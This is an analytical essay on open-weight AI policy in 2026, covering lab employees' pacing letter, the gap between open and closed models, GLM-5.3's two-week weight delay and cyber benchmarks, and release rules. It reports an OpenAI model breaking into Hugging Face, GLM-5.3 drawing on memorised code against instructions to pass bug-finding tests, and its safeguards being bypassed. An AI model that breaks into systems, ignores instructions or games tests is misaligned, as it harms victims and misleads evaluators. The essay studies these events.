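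The last of these documents, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, and 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed it within about a day (Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention open weights.

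Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to an outside count. An agreed pace might suit companies that are already ahead, because it could preserve their lead without the cost of defending it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter played down the danger of human extinction.

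Open weights matter to this proposal even though the letter doesn't mention them. If the leading American companies stopped for three months, a developer three months behind could catch up, and most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, said that the US government could use regulation to make American companies stop together, but that getting China to stop too would be much harder (Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*).

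### Whether to wait for a warning

Alexander fears AI takeover but does not want to fight open weights. In his August essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he takes the argument about freedom seriously. He thinks an open model is the only kind a user can really own, and that if AI becomes central to the economy, people without an open model could end up dependent on a few corporations.

He also thinks open weights add little to the danger of takeover. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, so there is no solution for careless hobbyists to ignore. If the big companies found one, they would be about six months ahead of the best open model. They could use that time to warn people and prepare, and their aligned models would still be stronger than any dangerous open model that followed.

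The weak point in Alexander's argument is the six-month gap, which he says has held for several years and will probably continue. Estimates published since 2025 range from about two to ten months, and the most recent estimate for general ability is about three. Even six months would give governments and companies little time to prepare.

Alexander writes in a footnote that he worried more about openness in 2016, when OpenAI planned to share its work, because he expected advanced AI to depend on clever algorithms, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading laboratory. Now people can use a downloaded model but cannot improve on it without enormous computing power. This is broadly right, but less reassuring as models get better at AI research. Clark noted that Kimi K3 had written software for programming graphics processors, which Moonshot said matched or beat the standard tools on the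 tests it supported. Moonshot did not claim to have used the software to train Kimi K3.

Some safety-minded people go further than Alexander and think open models near the frontier make the world safer by revealing dangers early. One argued in an online discussion that many people will try to misuse any open model, so society will see what it can do while the damage is still limited. A closed model, on this argument, may become much more dangerous inside a company before anyone outside finds out. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the point about closed models, since the OpenAI models responsible included a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

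The same incident shows that people can get a warning without open weights. An open model that trails closed models by several months reveals a danger only after the closed models have posed it for that long, as the argument's author partly accepted. Like Alexander's case for waiting, the argument also assumes that small disasters come before large ones. That assumption is more reasonable for hacking than for a pandemic or an AI system that hides its intentions until it is ready to act.

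Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, wants open models to stay a little behind closed ones. He sees a lag of a few months as a natural buffer for finding and fixing weaknesses, and thinks heavy restrictions would only postpone the problem while convincing people they no longer needed to prepare. In July he thought that even publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would do relatively minor harm. After a run of serious software vulnerabilities in October, he described the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) as when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He also took the strain on emergency cybersecurity teams as a sign that defenders were responding.

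Supporters of open weights drew a different lesson from the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared commentary describing this as a heroic stand by an open model. Alexander objected that the model had defended nothing, since the OpenAI system had already obtained its target and left by the time the investigators used GLM-5.2. The model explained some technical details but did not identify the culprit, which remained unknown until OpenAI discovered that it was itself responsible. Hugging Face's business also benefits when open models become more popular.

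Alexander is right about the sequence of events, but the defenders still needed help during an emergency and could get it only from a model they controlled. Lambert adds that banning open models in America would leave defenders there with guarded models while attackers abroad used unguarded ones. Developers of closed models could meet much of this need by approving defenders for fuller access before an emergency.

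### Faster, slower or following behind

People make conflicting claims about how open weights affect the race, and more than one could be true.

Part of the argument that open weights speed up the race is that they spread ideas. Lambert traces the example of Gated Delta Networks, a design that helps a model handle long texts. It appeared in late 2024, after much academic work. Moonshot used a related design in Kimi K3, and Alibaba and Nvidia adopted similar ones. Moonshot says that this and other changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. If a leading closed laboratory could reproduce even part of that gain, it could train a better model with the same chips.

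But this is mostly evidence about the effects of publishing research rather than releasing weights, since a weights file reveals a model's design but not the full recipe for training it. Moonshot's comparison is also with its own earlier model, so leading laboratories may already have had equally good methods.

Open weights could also speed up the race by increasing competition. A company whose lead shrinks from a year to three months may feel that it can no longer spend some months on safety. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories describe this kind of pressure, but closed competitors create it too. Alexander guessed that removing any one company from the race would slow progress by less than 10 per cent. If so, one developer's decision to publish probably has a small effect as well.

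Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, argued the opposite after Kimi K3's launch, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". His reasoning, which Greenblatt had offered more tentatively in 2025, is that cheap open models cut the closed companies' profits and so the money they can raise and spend on training. Lambert agrees and welcomes the effect, because it would give society more time and leave less power with a few companies. He does not expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies.

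The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown, and open weights could have the opposite effect. If good models are free, a company can charge high prices only for a clearly better one, so it has a reason to spend more on staying ahead. Cheap models may also create new uses for AI and attract more investment in chips.

If open models depend mainly on distillation, they follow the frontier without doing much to advance it. Amodei says distillation needs far less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level or ahead. Lambert disputes that limit because a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. He also thinks distillation from American models contributed relatively little to Kimi K3.

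The White House claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, but Semafor notes that some experts doubted it. The dates give some reason for doubt, since Fable 5 became public on 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3's launch, and was unavailable for part of that time. The dates do not rule out distillation late in training, or from earlier Claude models.

Distillation can also speed up the race without open weights. A developer can distil a closed model and keep the result private, so a ban on publishing weights would not prevent it. Open weights do make further distillation easier, because nobody can cut off access for someone running the model on their own computer. The July letter defended distillation as a normal technique and asked lawmakers not to confuse it with theft, a position that would protect any signatory that trains on other companies' outputs.

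### DeepSeek-R1 as an earlier test

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, 130 days earlier, without explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek described its training method and released the weights. Epoch AI described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

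Investors reacted much as one would expect from Ball's argument. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, partly because people feared that cheap models would reduce spending on chips. But spending did not fall. Over the following weeks Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta confirmed plans to invest a combined total of more than $300 billion that year, much of it in data centres. R1 is therefore evidence against a large and immediate slowdown. However, it was a weaker commercial rival than Kimi K3, which attracted so many customers that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

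R1 is also only limited evidence that open weights speed up the race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring some releases forward, and it released o3-mini on 31 January. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini and the more powerful o3 in December, before R1 was released, so it had not learned to build them from DeepSeek. R1 most clearly helped other developers behind the leaders, who now had a working example and a description of how to make one. It probably made reasoning models spread faster, but there is little sign that it gave the leaders a method they lacked.

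### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by giving both the same tests. They find the first closed model that did as well as the best open one and count the time between the two releases. For example, Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the Kimi model's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

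*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them in simulated computer networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it, but on the long attack it matched only one released nearly seven months before it.

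The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from many tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Epoch AI uses separate indexes for general capabilities and hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on the hacking index.

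| Source and date | Ability tested | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Several released January to September | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
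| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

The figures differ partly because the tests cover different abilities. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, and AISI's results depended on the length of the hacking task. The figures also depend on timing, because the gap grows by a day every day between open releases and can shrink suddenly when a new model is released. An average over several months will therefore differ from a measurement on launch day. The figures from AISI in July and Epoch AI in October come from different tests, so they do not show that the hacking gap widened.

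Developers can also train for well-known tests, deliberately or not. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, while Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. The gap was wider on CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs between languages, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. On that test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

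All these comparisons use closed models that companies have released or shown to testers. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier. AISI, however, thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tried hard to get their best performance.

AISI's follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same. On three new simulated networks with stronger security measures, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June, five months before Moonshot published the weights. Closed models had made some of their largest gains in hacking that spring, so the hacking ability that anyone can download rose substantially.

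When an open model catches up, it usually has weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI tested the model as Z.ai released it, so these results show the least help an attacker could get.

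### What would show that the frontier has sped up

A shrinking gap shows that open models are catching up, but not that they have made the frontier move faster. For example, the best closed model might gain 10 points a month on some index, while the best open model starts the year 80 points, or eight months, behind. If the open model gains 160 points that year, the gap falls to four months even though closed models have not sped up. If open releases instead made everyone improve at 15 points a month, the gap could remain at eight months and so give no sign of the acceleration.

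A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus Research measured the hacking tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. The Decoder reports that the length of these tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019 overall, and that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, that lag means closed models can complete tasks twice as long as open models can, compared with about 1.5 times as long if the doubling time were 9.8 months.

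Frontier models have therefore been improving faster at hacking, but the cause is unclear. Over the same period, companies spent far more on chips and began training models to reason, which OpenAI did before DeepSeek. To attribute some of the change to open weights, researchers would have to show that progress sped up after major open releases by more than the growth in computing power and staff can explain. That would be difficult because there have been so few major releases, all close together.

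Evidence from inside the companies would be more convincing. For example, a closed laboratory might have measured how much computing power it saved by adopting a method from an open model. Internal records might also show that a company shortened its safety tests or moved a launch forward because an open rival was about to appear. Altman's remark about R1 is a small piece of evidence of this kind, but an earlier launch doesn't imply an earlier discovery, and the company may have had the model ready anyway.

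Ball's claim would need similar evidence in the other direction, such as a company cancelling a training run or failing to raise money for one because customers had moved to open models. Falling prices would not be enough, because a company can charge less per request and still earn more as use grows.

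## GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, four weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, another Chinese developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), announced GLM-5.3. It held back the weights because of the model's capabilities and said it would publish them in about two weeks, after safety tests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

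The concern about GLM-5.3 was its hacking ability. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from later training, in which the model earned rewards for completing tasks in simulated workplaces. Some of the tasks involved finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the resulting ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai had trained for the skill, so the surprise must have been the size of the gain. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the company wanted a model that was better at finding flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them.

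### What happened before 28 August

The delay applied only to the weights. Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners, but within days ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 through the company's online service, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for users whose identity it had verified. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, and Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected open-source projects.

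Z.ai told Reuters that it had added protections by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring happen on Z.ai's servers, so only the trained refusals come with the download. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, had noted in July that people who host GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

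Zhipu published the GLM-5.3 weights on the evening of 28 August. In IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company says it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced hacking ability. The licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, which covers only a handful of cloud companies.

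Z.ai does not seem to have published any findings from the assessment. The GLM-5.3 model card has benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but nothing about what the testers tried, what went wrong or what the company changed. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss reported its results, though not the scores that would have stopped the release. With GLM-5.3, outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. The company announced the approximate release date before it finished testing, which suggests that it didn't expect such a result.

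*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai had already released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while those of the full model were still due. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), Anthropic later found that Flash could build a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This is weak evidence, because the source is a summary that AI agents wrote from an article in The Decoder. If the finding is right, people could download a model capable of attacking a browser while Z.ai was still testing the bigger one.

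### How good is it at hacking?

Z.ai published these scores at launch:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

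(The model card lists the Claude scores under Fable 5. Reuters gives them as scores for Mythos 5, which is the same model without its cybersecurity safeguards.)

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on real bugs in open-source programs. As noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains, the model has to write an input that triggers an already known bug in a way that a checking tool can detect. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on this test by ten or eleven tasks in a single run. Headlines made much of the result, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

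The other two tests involve exploits, which are working attacks that make use of a flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It gives credit for each of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 per cent is not the share of attempts in which it broke into the browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent in the July assessment that NIST published, yet it never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 bugs. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 bugs. Z.ai's own run gave Kimi K3 almost the same score, 32.2 per cent, which is a reason to trust how Z.ai ran the test.

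ExploitGym has 869 tasks involving ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. GLM-5.3 solved 12 per cent of them with a two-hour limit and 15 per cent with a six-hour limit. GPT-5.6 Sol gained much more from the extra time, going from 25 to 34 per cent.

Outside testers mostly agreed with Z.ai about the model's ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

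Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference well within the range of chance. The two are therefore effectively level. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Z.ai's table shows GLM-5.3 far behind at exploitation, but it compares GLM-5.3 with the later and stronger Mythos 5.

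Fasano and colleagues also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak, and reported that the methods that bypassed them failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has asked for mandatory safety tests, so it benefits if readers conclude that a cheap Chinese rival is dangerous. But Irregular, a separate company, also saw no refusals when it ran the model through 13 simulated attacks.

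Irregular's scenarios are closer to a real break-in than the benchmarks are, because each has several interdependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, using one compromised application to reach a network's internal services, working across several machines and extracting the target data. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

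Irregular also found a problem with tests of this kind. It had planted bugs in open-source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on a memory of the code. It repeatedly output memorised code even when Irregular forbade it to. A model that remembers the original version can find a planted bug by noticing what has changed, but this won't work on an undiscovered flaw that is in the original too. So GLM-5.3 may be worse at finding new flaws than its results suggest, although the same may be true of closed models, in which Irregular saw similar behaviour.

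### Alarm and welcome

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with close to the best hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the July letter against premature restrictions on open models, so Brockman's warning was more than the usual criticism from a closed company. It was also awkward, because OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

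Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the emergency had already begun. Criminals depend on many kinds of work, from buying stolen access to moving money, and Saxe argued that a capable agent running privately could help with much of it. They could direct teams of such agents through the stages of a break-in. On this view, being able to finish a browser exploit matters less than having a competent assistant that nobody can cut off, and GLM-5.2 had provided one in June.

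Z.ai presented the model as useful to defenders, and argued that a few closed companies should not control the best defensive tools. Wagner described the plan as Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics", because it treats openness as an advantage. He also saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights. Wired's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) said that GLM-5.3 could give companies a cheaper way to scan their systems for weaknesses. noze, an Italian technology company, was looking forward to the weights because clients could have their code and network settings analysed without sending them to anyone.

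Researchers who study attacks had the most to gain. Hanna Foerster told Hall that some providers of closed models give special access to people working on defence, but that academics studying offence find it much harder to get. These academics need a model that will attempt an attack, and they can download one without applying for access.

### What two weeks can buy

Z.ai's register of security flaws gives a rough idea of how much a two-week delay could achieve. On 18 August, ten days before anyone could download the model, the register listed 2,436 flaws that the company and its partners had found in 269 software projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them critical or high severity. It had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, as is normal while software makers work on fixes.

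Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret protects users only as long as attackers cannot find it themselves. If GLM-5.3 helped Z.ai's partners find these flaws, it can presumably help others find many of them too. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to repair each one. If makers repaired the 2,383 secret flaws at a steady rate over 90 days, they would have repaired about 370 after two weeks, leaving about 2,010 unrepaired when the weights were released. The actual number of unrepaired flaws could be lower, since repairs for some may already have been ready.

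A repair also has to reach users. A company that runs its own website can install a repair the same day, but owners of phones and home routers may take months to install it, or never do so. Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in October were an example.

Checking is also slow. noze points to a CyberGym experiment in which AI agents looked for new bugs and produced 759 crashes. People examined the crashes by hand and found nine previously unknown flaws. That is about 84 crashes per new flaw, so at half an hour per crash, a person would spend about 42 hours to find one. Current models probably produce fewer crashes per new flaw, but giving defenders a better model for two weeks still mostly adds to the reports that people have to check. An attacker has to check crashes too, but can stop at the first useful flaw, while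 the defender has to check them all.

Defenders got most of their warning from Anthropic, which announced Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai's two-week delay extended that head start by perhaps an eighth. The delay may have mattered more to projects outside Glasswing, particularly the small open-source ones that Z.ai offered to scan.

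The delay gave Z.ai time to retrain refusals, watch how customers used the hosted model and give security teams notice. Its partners could write tests, but they could hardly run a proper study and wait for the company to act on it, as outside researchers had done during the nine-month release of GPT-2. Watching customers probably revealed little about misuse, because only verified users could access the most sensitive functions and attackers could wait for the weights.

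Z.ai could have tied the release to repairs instead of a date, for instance by waiting until software makers had dealt with most of the 1,097 serious flaws. That would have made the delay more useful to defenders, but the release would then have depended on volunteers who maintain software in their spare time, and each new scan would have added flaws to the list. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by keeping their restrictions in place. Organisations have to register to use the models that are best at exploitation, and the weights stay private.

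### The same base model was already public

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June under a licence with almost no conditions. Everything GLM-5.3 gained came from further training, so somebody else could in principle have trained the same skills into GLM-5.2 even if GLM-5.3 had been withheld.

Reproducing GLM-5.3's training would have been hard in practice. Z.ai needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents create them, and sometimes the rewards too. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai has described this method in outline but has not released the training data or said what the computing cost. A rival laboratory or a well-funded government could probably do something similar within months, but a small criminal group could not, and certainly not in two weeks. A cheaper option for someone with moderate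 means was distillation, which meant paying for GLM-5.3 through the online service, collecting its answers and training GLM-5.2 on them. Nobody knows how much of GLM-5.3's skill would have carried over.

An audit before release can miss much of what a base model could do with more training. OpenAI's extra training to make gpt-oss better at hacking achieved little, but Z.ai's extra training more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. A tester who measured the released version of GLM-5.2 in June would have seen less than half of what the same base model could reach by August. Worst-case fine-tuning is meant to catch this, but the tester would have had to put in something like the effort of Z.ai's own developers.

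If Moonshot would have released Kimi K3.1 Pro regardless, Z.ai could have kept this level of hacking ability from the public for about ten weeks by withholding GLM-5.3's weights permanently. That is about five times as long as the delay it chose, but less than Project Zero's 90 days. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 68 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. It is probably better at hacking than GLM-5.3, since Britain's AI Security Institute judged it comparable to Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

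### Harm and benefit since the release

As of early December 2026, investigators do not appear to have publicly tied any real attack to GLM-5.3. In the week of the launch, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but that was before anyone could download the full model. The serious vulnerabilities that worried Nathan Lambert in October came after the release, but the timing alone is not enough to link them to it.

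The *GLM-5.3* model card showed 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions made by others. Le Fil IA says that versions without safeguards are also in circulation. None of this shows what people do with the model, and the download count doesn't show how many users it has, because one company's servers can account for many downloads.

The hardware requirements keep out some casual users. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes and calls the hurdle brutal. But noze describes a program that runs GLM-5.2, which is the same size, in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading the rest of the model from disk as needed. The program is slow, but that matters little to somebody who can leave it running for a week.

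The benefits are better documented, but most of the evidence concerns the period before the weights were public. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) describes the 2,436 flaws as verified and says they include long-hidden bugs in Android, Windows and macOS. One security company, Clouditera, submitted 1,364 of them, or 56 per cent, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. It is unclear how much of this work the model did, since the partners are experts with their own tools and Z.ai credits its GLM models in general. The partners also worked through controlled access, so their results are evidence for giving defenders a capable model, not for publishing the weights.

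Hugging Face's investigation of the OpenAI break-in is a better example of what access to weights adds, but Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. With GLM-5.3, research has benefited most clearly so far. Irregular tested the officially released weights and could report its findings on memorised code and broken instructions, and Apollo Research has studied how the model reasons about its own training.

The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports on criminals and spies who used AI agents in break-ins. Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers were using its service. Z.ai has no usage records for downloaded copies, and victims can rarely tell from their logs of an intruder's actions which model the intruder used. The public only learned that WormGPT ran on GPT-J because its seller told a customer.

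## Rules for releasing weights

Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai alone decided what to test, how long to wait and what result would stop the release. OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI had the same freedom with their models. Most proposed rules would either give someone else a say in these decisions or make the developer financially responsible if it chooses badly.

### An independent board

The mildest proposal, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021), was that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors could make sure that a wide range of people get access when a developer releases a model in stages. A developer that chooses who gets early access can favour some testers and manipulate public opinion of its product, and testers may worry that they will lose access over an unflattering finding.

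The board would not decide whether a developer could publish. The researchers thought release did more good than harm. Like EleutherAI, they reasoned that the most powerful attackers could build their own models, so the harm to weigh against release comes from people who can use a model but could not build one. In 2021 they expected such people to write spam and fake reviews and to cheat in tests. The reasoning still holds, but the list of harms is out of date because GLM-5.3 can write working browser exploits for them.

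A board could have helped with gpt-oss, because OpenAI chose its own reviewers and had the right to approve METR's account of the review. But a board would need time to recruit testers and hear back from them, and it could hardly have done so in the two weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

### Tiers and safety margins

Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show to be safe. Their proposal amounts to four levels:

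| Level | Who gets what |
|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights |
| Verified access | Credentialed researchers can download the weights if they keep them secure, as with some collections of medical data |
| Sandbox | Researchers can experiment with the model but cannot copy the weights |
| No release | Nobody outside the developer gets access |

Government AI safety institutes would set the limits and design the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues do not propose numerical limits.

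*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, uses a similar scheme that sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage access to a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, wrote the framework with Concordia AI and so helped draft rules for its own releases.

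The framework's most useful idea is a wider safety margin for open weights. Tse and colleagues would judge an open model by its results after worst-case fine-tuning, and would treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. That capability limit can rise if society gets better at coping with the risks, for example because DNA manufacturers screen more of their orders.

Other parts of the framework are convenient for Z.ai. It reserves the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open models that beat the best closed ones, while models well below the frontier need only light checks. Chinese open models usually trail the best closed models by months, so they would rarely face the strictest requirements, however dangerous they became. Tse and colleagues also present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access without saying which zone it was in. If it was in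 the yellow zone, their own reasoning counts against publishing the weights two weeks later, because access restrictions stop working once anyone can download them.

They leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. The evidence is thin, but they accept that nobody can retract published weights, which is the main reason to expect open release to make a loss of control harder to reverse.

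### One model through the tiers

Suppose a government institute tests a developer's new model for knowledge of dangerous biology. Human experts score 60 on the test (all numbers here are invented). The institute lets companies sell access to a closed model that scores up to 60 in normal use, but it allows open release only if the model scores 50 or less after worst-case fine-tuning.

Heron refuses most of the questions in normal use and so scores 15, which allows the developer to sell access to it. After fine-tuning, it scores 56, which is within the closed limit but six points over the open limit.

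The developer then considers verified access for 500 researchers. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. With 50 researchers it is about 5 per cent. Meta's first LLaMA models leaked within weeks of Meta sharing them. The developer therefore sends the weights to the 50 people who most need them and gives the other 450 access to a sandbox.

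A year later, the developer might train a new version without the dangerous biology and score 44 after fine-tuning, which would allow open release. Or DNA manufacturers might start screening nearly every order, and the institute might raise the open limit to 57, high enough to release the original Heron.

But suppose a developer in another country first publishes a model that scores 58. Heron is still over the limit, but keeping it private now protects hardly anyone. The institute can keep the limit and put its own country's developers at a disadvantage, or drop it and let the least cautious country set the standard for everyone. Özcan and colleagues hope safety institutes in different countries can avoid this by agreeing on tests and limits, but acknowledge that the institutes have very different priorities.

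The institute could also get the limit wrong. In the commentary *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warned that nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities, and that an open model that passes a badly designed test spreads around the world.

### Liability and insurance

The researchers who ran the Llama 2 hackathon proposed making developers who publish weights liable for catastrophes, with insurance to cover the cost. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. An insurer would have to estimate the danger before agreeing to cover a release, so officials would not need to decide how much danger to allow.

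Catastrophes are too large for insurance to work well. Suppose that publishing a model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people. At $1 million per life, the low end of Greenblatt's range, the damage would be $30 trillion, and the expected damage $300 million a year. A premium that high would persuade many developers to keep their weights private. But no insurer could pay out $30 trillion. If the policy paid at most $10 billion, the expected payout would be only $100,000 a year, and the premium would reflect about one three-thousandth of the expected damage.

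Liability is better suited to smaller harms, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. Even then, the hospital would have trouble proving which model the attacker used. Tse and colleagues add that it is unsettled who is responsible when someone alters a released model to cause harm.

### What governments have done

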